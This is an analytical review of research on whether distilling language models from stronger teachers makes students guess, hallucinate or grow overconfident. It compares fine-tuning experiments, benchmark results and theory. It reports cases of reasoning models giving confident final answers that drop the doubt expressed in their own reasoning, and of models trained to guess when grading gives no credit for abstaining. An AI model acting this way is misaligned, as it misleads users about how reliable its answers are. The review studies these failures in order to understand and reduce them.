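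The lowest-loss student gives Oslo a probability of 0.30, Bergen 0.15, Trondheim 0.10 and each small town 0.01. It gives "I don't know" a probability of zero. If it samples its answers, it will be right about 13% of the time ($0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 45 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.13$). If it always gives the most probable answer, it will answer Oslo for every painter and be right 30% of the time.

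In one sense this student is perfectly calibrated, since it gives Oslo a probability of 30% and Oslo is right 30% of the time. But it writes "She was born in Oslo", which is also what the teacher writes when it has the answer. The student's uncertainty shows only in the token probabilities, which most users never see. If the teacher gave "I don't know" a probability of 1% on every question and each wrong town 0.01%, the best student would abstain about 58% of the time under reverse KL and 1% of the time under forward KL.

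A less complete teacher causes both kinds of error. Suppose a student knows 20 of 100 painters, and its teacher answers for 60 and says "I don't know" for the other 40, with gaps unrelated to the student's. Copying the teacher, the student names a town for 48 of the 80 painters it doesn't know and abstains on 8 of the 20 it does. Real teachers and students both tend to know the famous painters, so a larger teacher would seldom abstain where its student had the answer. A better-informed teacher is therefore more likely to cause guessing than needless abstention.

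### A controlled test with PaLM 2-S

Gekhman and colleagues built their experiment around a way to measure what a model knows before fine-tuning. They took short questions about people, places and works from EntityQuestions, a set derived from Wikidata, and put each one to the PaLM 2-S base model 170 times. There were ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled ones. The results sorted the questions into four categories:

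| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, sampled answer sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

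The upper three categories together count as Known. The researchers varied the share of Unknown examples while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They then related test accuracy to how many training examples of each kind the model had learned to reproduce:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the $N$s are the numbers of examples learned. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes over the data.

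The damage also extended to kinds of question that were not in the training data. On seven such relations, the coefficients had the same signs but were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore worsen its answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

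They also trained separate models on one category at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent, for all questions and for the HighlyKnown ones alone:

| Training examples | All, best stopping point | All, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, best stopping point | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
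| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

At the best stopping point, the model trained only on Unknown facts still answered nearly all the HighlyKnown questions correctly. After 50 passes it got almost half of them wrong, although the base model had answered them reliably. Fine-tuning can store new facts, but in this experiment the model lost many old ones in the process and answered only 3.2% of new Unknown questions correctly.

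Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, removing them helped a lot, and it helped more when there were more of them. In this experiment, stopping early was about as good as filtering. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when training on many tasks at once, since each task may have its own best stopping point.

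Relabelling the Unknown examples as "I don't know" had a larger effect. In the half-and-half run, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%.

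The experiment is careful, but its main measure is only indirect evidence of guessing. Without the relabelling, the model answers every question both before and after it learns the Unknown facts, so a fall in accuracy reflects lost correct answers and is not evidence that the model has become more willing to answer. The relabelling result is closer to the original argument, because the labels on unfamiliar questions determined whether the model guessed or abstained.

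Gekhman and colleagues used true labels that were a few words long, whereas a teacher in distillation writes paragraphs and makes mistakes. They tested only one model, and the harm appeared mainly after many passes over the data.

### Wrong answers resemble the unfamiliar training labels

The averaging argument makes a more specific prediction, which is that a model's wrong answers should look like the labels on the training questions it could not answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on Llama 2 7B. They call the expected fallback an intelligent "blind guess", the single distribution that minimises the loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

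$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. With cross-entropy loss, the blind guess is the distribution of labels in that set. For a student that cannot tell the unfamiliar questions apart, this distribution is again $\bar{q}$.

Their cleanest test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They trained one model on data in which the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. They trained a second on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half each, while those to familiar questions were still spread evenly. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and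 the second's approached half B and half C. The test questions gave no reason to favour B or C, so the pattern must have come from the unfamiliar training examples.

An experiment on TriviaQA compared three sets of training labels. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, abstained more instead. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to what it knew, and its rate of abstention did not change with familiarity. A teacher's refusals will therefore help a student only to the extent that they fall on questions the student also can't answer.

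Kang and colleagues found the same problem in reward models. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model that both reward models were built from. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of answers. Only the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. When they used each reward model to train Llama to write biographies, 53% of Llama's claims were true with the GPT-3.5 reward model and 64% with the other. For film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

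Longer answers behave in a similar way. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on ordinary assistant conversations. They split each training answer into separate claims and checked which of them the base model could recall. Then they varied only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge, keeping the prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals the same. The test was to write biographies of 500 people:

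| Known claims in training | Biography claims supported by evidence | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. The averaging argument predicts this. When the training answers contain nothing unfamiliar, refusal is the usual response to an unfamiliar subject, but adding many unfamiliar claims makes answering the usual response. Training on answers in which half the claims were unknown did as much damage as training on answers in which all were unknown. However, the answers with more unknown claims also contained fewer claims overall, which the researchers could not control for. The drawback of the first model's caution was that it made fewer supported claims in total than the other two.

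These experiments vary what the training text contains, but none of them varies who the teacher is. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, came closer to that. They put TriviaQA questions to two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Where a model answered correctly they kept the answer as a label, and where it failed they wrote "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are averages over evaluations after one to five passes:

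| Labels based on | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model's own knowledge | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| The 13B model's knowledge | 45% | 9% | 47% |

Wee and Baghdadi report that wrong answers rose by 125% on average, as the argument predicts. The student trained on the larger model's labels abstained on about 1,570 fewer questions than the one trained on its own labels, and about half of the extra answers were right. Training on its own labels had therefore made the student withhold answers it could produce. Whether the extra answers are worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the two students would score about the same at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

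The figures are also noisy. The second student's wrong answers went from 1,459 to 2,150 to 1,134 over the last three passes. The two models were fairly close in size, and the labels included "I don't know" for every question the larger one missed. A commercial teacher that rarely abstains would give its student far fewer such examples.

### Guessing and forgetting

The fall in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues measured may have a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested them on other HighlyKnown questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts.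 Without the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy can therefore fall without dozens of passes.

To find the cause, researchers invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. The researchers reasoned that if the harm came from a habit of answering without grounds, the form of the names should not matter. A million facts about name-like places cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas random identifiers cut it by no more than 4 points at any scale. Names partly made of identifier fragments fell in between. With 10,000 facts, the losses rose from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones.

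Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main driver is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. In their simplified account of the model's memory, the push on a stored fact is proportional to the overlap between the two names' internal representations:

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

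Here $\delta_y$ is the change in the old place's score for answer $y$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ represent the two places. The vectors $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer comes to score higher than the right one.

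This convincingly explains why a fine-tuned model gets wrong what it used to get right, but it is weaker evidence against learned guessing. A model can easily distinguish random identifiers from real names, so under the averaging argument a habit learned on identifiers need not carry over to cities. The test questions were also all HighlyKnown, and the averaging argument barely applies to questions for which the student has a firm answer. Interference probably accounts for much of the accuracy that PaLM 2-S lost. Kang's results, where the model copied an arbitrary preference for B and C, are better evidence of guessing.

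Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. This is output-only distillation on prose written by a real teacher model. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below the base model's. Accuracy also fell in the controlled experiments, but the net loss here is small.

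Some overconfidence arises before any teacher is involved. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. Their baseline was the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each birthplace is but nothing about individuals, like the student in the Norwegian painters example. The models reached this baseline early and stayed there for some time. When they began to learn facts about individuals, their predictions for people outside the training data became overconfident, although less confident than for people they had trained on. The well-spread token probabilities in the derivation are therefore a best case, and a real student may be overconfident where the derivation predicts well-spread probabilities.

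Fine-tuning these models on new people damaged what they had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. A toy network without attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, behaved similarly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the loss mainly to changes in the feed-forward layers, where models store many of their associations, an explanation that fits the interference account.

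### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI offer a rival explanation, that models guess because answers on tests are marked right or wrong and "I don't know" earns no credit. Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests will get one that guesses, even if its training text matches its knowledge perfectly.

Their lower bound on errors about rare facts also implies that these errors do not require a knowledge gap between teacher and student. The bound applies to any model that is calibrated in their sense, even one trained on error-free dialogues in which the answer is sometimes "I don't know". A model could avoid these errors by answering only questions on a fixed list and saying "I don't know" to the rest, but training it to match the distribution of text does not teach it to do this.

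Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that labels and grading can each produce guessing without the other. Their supervised runs had no grader, so the labels alone determined how the model responded to unfamiliar questions. They also trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, a guess could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the answer had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model increasingly abstained.

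In output-only distillation, no grader scores the student during training, but grading probably still affects it in two ways. A teacher tuned for benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining will seldom abstain, and the student learns to abstain just as rarely, even on questions it knows less about than the teacher. Developers may then choose between versions of the student by accuracy, which favours those that guess. Grading the student better would address only the second effect, because a student trained on the outputs of a teacher that always answers has no examples of abstaining to learn from.

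## Do distilled models hallucinate more than the models they were built from?

Controlled experiments on training text suggest that copying a better-informed teacher should make a student guess more. One way to check this is to compare released models before and after distillation. In the main study of this kind, all five distilled models answered factual questions less accurately on average than the models they started from, though most of the drops were small. In another study, distilled models declined questions about recent events much less often than ordinary assistants of the same size. Neither finding shows that copying a teacher was the cause, because models that learned to reason without a stronger teacher often get worse at factual questions too.

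### Accuracy before and after

Reports from developers pointed in opposite directions. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on SimpleQA after reasoning training, while OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference by grouping released models according to how they had learned to reason. They tested the models on all of SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, and had Qwen3-32B grade the answers. Five of the models had learned to reason by distillation alone. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

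| Student | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 | −9.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 | −0.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 | −1.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | −2.0 |

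Four of the five averages fell by less than 3 points. The exception is the smallest student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost almost half its correct answers on SimpleQA and a quarter of those on TriviaQA. The averages understate the losses on SimpleQA, where scores were already low. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained a point on TriviaQA but lost 5 points on SimpleQA, more than a fifth of its correct answers there. SimpleQA was written to be hard for GPT-4, so this pattern could mean distillation mainly harms recall of rarer facts. However, the 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen shows the opposite pattern, and five models are too few to settle the question.

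The prompts are a weakness in this comparison. Base models don't reliably answer in the expected form, so Yao and colleagues gave them three worked examples and used the same examples in the prompts for the reasoning models. But DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that worked examples consistently lower R1's performance. If the models distilled from R1 share this sensitivity, the examples that helped the base models also made the distilled models perform worse.

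Yao and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason in other ways. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Others were trained from a base model with reinforcement learning alone.

| How the model learned to reason | Models | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |
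| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the two-stage process generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. The contrast is less clean than it looks in the table because the comparison models differ. Each distilled model was compared with the model it started from, but three of the four two-stage models were compared with one that already had ordinary assistant training. Both scores for Qwen3-32B come from the same model, with its reasoning mode switched on and off, so its gain shows that thinking before answering helped but is not evidence about the effect of training. Yao and colleagues trained none of these models themselves, so they could not hold the data or the length of training constant.

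### Loops and contradictions

Yao and colleagues then described two patterns in the wrong answers. In one, flaw repetition, a model makes repeated attempts that look new but follow the same faulty idea. They asked DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It repeated one supposed quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer.

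In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but added that it was not entirely confident. It then answered Fred Hager without expressing any doubt. The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the group was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names are wrong. The missing doubt is the more serious honesty problem, because the user would have needed that warning.

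Neither pattern explains most of the errors. The researchers had Qwen3-32B check the wrong answers of three models:

| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning alone) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (both stages) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

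At least 80% of the distilled model's wrong answers showed neither pattern. Mismatches were about as rare as in the two-stage model. The two models differed in repetition, but the two-stage model was more than four times as large, which could explain some of that difference. A loop that never reaches an answer also lowers accuracy, but it isn't a hallucination because the model has told the user nothing false.

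Contradictions may be more common when the question is faulty. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the initial rate. The reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, often identifies such a gap. Even when it does so explicitly, the model still makes up an answer more than 40% of the time.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that matched its most common answer. The expected calibration error rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.112 to 0.127 for the R1-distilled Qwen of the same size. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Distillation therefore worsened calibration in both Qwen students. However, agreement between repeated answers is a poor measure of how confident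 each one sounds.

Last, they tested whether a model that no longer expresses its uncertainty still represents it internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% before distillation to 47.2% after. They conclude that distillation and reinforcement learning alone each partly erase information about uncertainty.

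This experiment gives no usable evidence about what distilled models represent internally. Those two figures are identical to the Llama models' accuracies on TriviaQA, and seven of the other eight figures in the probing table also match TriviaQA accuracies. One probe reportedly scored 15.5% at predicting whether a model's answers were right or wrong, and the model's own accuracy was also 15.5%. A classifier that always predicted "wrong" would have been right about 84% of the time. The question-answering scores most likely ended up in the wrong table.

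### Very low scores on hallucination tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report much larger differences. They compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants on the misconceptions benchmark TruthfulQA and two other tests, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, which has 450 questions in Chinese, a judge model decided whether each answer was truthful. HaluEval-QA gives a question with two candidate answers, one of them false, and asks which is correct. Higher is better throughout:

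| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

The HaluEval-QA scores are a doubtful measure of hallucination. Picking one of the two answers at random would score 50%, but the distilled Qwen scored 11.6%. Either it strongly preferred the false answers or, more plausibly, many of its responses were unusable. If its usable answers were random guesses, about three quarters of its responses must have been unusable. Li and Ng's prompt required the final answer to appear between special tags, so a small model that loops or ignores the format would fail for that reason alone. The small Qwen and Llama assistants also scored below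 chance, so the problem isn't limited to distilled models.

The Qwen pair is also flawed because DeepSeek built its 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen students from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, not from the general assistants in these comparisons. A gap between the students and those assistants may therefore have existed before distillation.

Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. The second most common error was giving a wrong answer after correct reasoning, a more damaging form of the mismatch Yao and colleagues described. R1 is the teacher in this family of models, so these errors can arise without distillation from a stronger model.

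### Declining less often

A fall in accuracy could mean that a model invents more answers or that it abstains more. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were equally accurate, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of subjects and Gemma on 58.7%. The difference arose because Llama abstained more. Yao and colleagues graded unattempted questions separately but report only accuracy, so their results can't distinguish invention from abstention.

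*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to answer questions from RealTimeQA, a collection of questions about the news. The questions dated from August to December 2025, after every tested model's training data ended. Four R1-distilled students declined 8.2% of them on average, compared with 26.7% for the four ordinary assistants matched with them.

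Kini and colleagues also report exact matches with the reference answer and responses that contain it among other words. Adding the two gives an approximate share of right answers, and what remains is wrong or unusable:

| Model size | Right: assistant | Right: distilled | Declined: assistant | Declined: distilled | Remainder: assistant | Remainder: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11% | 7% | 29% | 13% | 60% | 80% |
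| Qwen 7B | 13% | 11% | 17% | 12% | 70% | 77% |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 18% | 37% | 7% | 48% | 76% |
| Qwen 14B | 20% | 23% | 24% | 0.4% | 56% | 77% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 27% | 8% | 58% | 77% |

If no response counted as a refusal also contained the right answer, the two groups were right equally often on average, and the distilled models' extra attempts produced mostly wrong or unusable answers. This is closer to the predicted failure than a drop in accuracy would be. The largest distilled model declined only one of about 230 questions.

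Refusing all of these questions would not have been ideal either. One asks which illness could be more severe in the US because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, which a model can reasonably guess without having read the news. A better test is whether a model declines more often when questions are about events after its training data ends. On questions from 2023, within the models' training period, the assistants declined 11.5% and the distilled models 5.0%. The assistants were more than twice as likely to decline the later questions as the 2023 ones, while the distilled models' rate rose by only 3 points.

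But distillation may not have removed this caution. DeepSeek built all four from models without the corresponding assistant training, although Kini and colleagues describe the distilled models as converted assistants. Such training often includes examples of when to decline, so the distilled models may never have learned this. Testing the starting models would help show whether distillation removed the caution or the models never had it.

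Other results in the same study also make it hard to generalise about distillation, because two groups of models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning failed in opposite ways. The second group, labelled "supervised fine-tuning", consists of three s1.1 models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind the s1 models as distilled, so these are arguably distilled models too. They declined 77% of the 2025 questions. They also declined 74% of the 2023 questions and never matched a reference answer exactly, which looks more like a general failure to answer than good judgement.

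### Teacher, long reasoning or mathematics?

Distilling a reasoning model changes at least three things at once. The student copies a better-informed model, starts writing long chains of reasoning, and trains mostly on mathematics and code. Any of these changes could affect how it answers factual questions.

The argument about the teacher's knowledge applies most clearly to training answers that state facts about the world. Solutions to algebra problems contain few of these, but about 200,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples covered other subjects, such as writing, factual questions and translation. The students could have learned to guess from those samples, but none of these studies tested the samples' effect separately.

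Models can suffer these losses without a stronger teacher. Yao and colleagues tested two models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The one distilled from R1 lost 2.3 points on SimpleQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The other, DAPO-Qwen-32B, was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with no teacher, and lost 3.8 and 5.6 points. This doesn't show that having a teacher protects a model, because the two methods differ in many ways. But narrow training can cause such losses by itself, so a drop in the distilled model's scores doesn't establish that R1 caused it.

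Chen and colleagues found the same problem in long answers. They used six sets of prompts, including requests for biographies, and checked the answers with an automatic method that splits each one into claims and searches the web for support. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to reason about facts.

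| Model | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 |
| The same Llama, fine-tuned on its own reasoning | 55.9% | 17.5 |
| The same Llama, after further reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 |

R1's answers were less accurate than DeepSeek-V3's and contained fewer supported claims, so R1 was not just trading accuracy for detail. QwQ gave more supported claims than its counterpart but even more unsupported ones. These results appear to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that R1 was better than DeepSeek-V3 at short factual questions. Both studies compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, so the type of test probably explains much of the difference. Reasoning may help a model recall one fact but do little to keep thirty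 claims in a biography accurate.

The Llama results suggest that long reasoning is not harmful in itself. Chen and colleagues had Llama write ten reasoned answers to each of 3,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest share of supported claims. Fine-tuning Llama on these answers raised the share of supported claims in its output by 11 points but made its answers less detailed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both factual accuracy and relevance then raised the share further and restored the detail. Because Llama wrote its own training answers, they were less likely to depend on facts it lacked. But the researchers also selected those answers for accuracy, which may explain some of the gain.

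Reasoning also makes some models abstain more and others less. *HalluHard* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding reasoning reduced abstention, but reports that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more in thinking mode, especially on obscure subjects. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

The remaining explanation is the narrow choice of training tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy, and the results for models trained without a teacher fit this view. A model trained this way may score worse without having lost its facts. On average, training changed DeepMath-Zero's parameters less than a twenty-fifth as much as distillation changed those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA, compared with 6 for the distilled Qwen. Small changes can still interfere with stored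 facts, but DeepMath-Zero may also have retained many of them and failed to produce them because it got stuck repeating itself or answered badly.

The reward used in training matters as well as the subject. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions, and rewarded or penalised each reasoning step according to whether supplied evidence supported it. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2 to 58.4, and its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 35.7 to 75.5. Training on the same data with a reward only for correct final answers produced lower scores on HaluEval-QA and the same 500 problems. Mathematical reasoning can therefore improve without a loss of factual accuracy.

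The evidence suggests that training a model to reason without also training it to be factual often makes its factual answers worse, whether or not it has a stronger teacher. A better-informed teacher may worsen the problem, but comparisons of released models can't show by how much.

### A comparison that would isolate the teacher

A direct test would train copies of one student on the same prompts and change only who wrote the answers. One copy would train on a stronger model's answers, and another on the student's own answers, including "I don't know" where it lacked the fact. The two sets of answers would need to match in length, format and number of examples. Researchers would repeat this with factual and mathematical prompts, and with and without long reasoning, which makes eight kinds of training run. They would also have to test the student before training and sort the test questions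 by whether it could already answer them.

The three explanations predict different results. If the teacher's knowledge is the cause, the student with the stronger teacher should give more wrong answers on unfamiliar questions, mainly after training on factual prompts. If narrow mathematical training is the cause, both students should get worse after it, regardless of where the solutions came from. If long reasoning is the cause, both should get worse whenever the training answers include it. To test these predictions, researchers would have to count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unusable responses separately.

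Wee and Baghdadi's comparison of labels from a 7- and a 13-billion-parameter model covers a small part of this experiment, and only for short trivia answers. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full experiment for hallucination.

*TraceForge* (2026) comes closest in design. In one comparison, it kept the questions and final answers fixed and changed only the reasoning that the student copied. Training on reasoning rewritten in a form familiar to the student's model family gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than training on the teacher's own reasoning. So who wrote the reasoning affects what a student learns, even when the final answers are identical. But these gains are in task scores, and a student can score higher while still inventing an answer to every question it gets wrong.

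## Does the teacher's confidence pass to the student without its knowledge?

Students quickly pick up an assured tone, but few studies so far have measured their confidence directly. Those that have find distilled students overconfident in most settings. The evidence that distillation makes overconfidence worse is weaker, because the student's accuracy often rises along with its confidence. It is clearest where training raises confidence without improving accuracy.

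### A teacher that can see the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with privileged context, such as a correct solution, in its prompt. The student writes an answer and ends with a line giving its confidence between 0 and 1. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on every token, including those in the confidence line.

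A teacher that is given the solution can justifiably report high confidence. The student learns to report the same high confidence, but it won't have the solution when users ask it questions. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in three propositions, which address whether the student can match the teacher's confidence, how the context narrows the teacher's output, and why the target confidence is too high.

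Write $X$ for the question, $Z$ for the privileged context, and $R$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of success given the question alone is $\mu(X) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$, and the chance given the context as well is $\mu_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 \mid X, Z)$. If $Z$ carries any information about correctness beyond what is in $X$, no function of the question alone can equal $\mu_T$. The function $g$ that comes closest in squared error is $\mu(X)$ itself, and some error always remains:

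$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\right] > 0$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the teacher sees context that reveals whether each attempt is right. The teacher's confidence is then 1 on 40% of attempts and 0 on the rest. A student that sees only the question can do no better than to report 0.4 every time, which leaves an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But 0.4 is also the honest answer because it equals the model's accuracy, so failing to match the teacher doesn't by itself make the student overconfident.

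The next proposition concerns entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Let $A$ be the model's reasoning and answer. On average, the context reduces the entropy of $A$ by the amount of information it carries about $A$, written $I(A; Z \mid X)$:

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

If four ways of solving a problem are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a worked solution then points to one of them, the entropy falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reverse KL loss forces the student's distribution to become equally narrow, and that the student turns this narrowness into a high stated confidence. The student's distribution could plausibly narrow this way in training, but the equation shows only that the teacher is more certain. If the worked solutions pointed to each of the four methods equally often, the lowest-loss student would still spread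 its probability evenly over all four, under either direction of the KL divergence.

The last proposition is the one that predicts overconfidence. Developers don't choose the context at random. They supply demonstrations and correct solutions, which raise the teacher's chance of success, so on average the target is too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(X, Z) - \mu(X)\right] > 0$$

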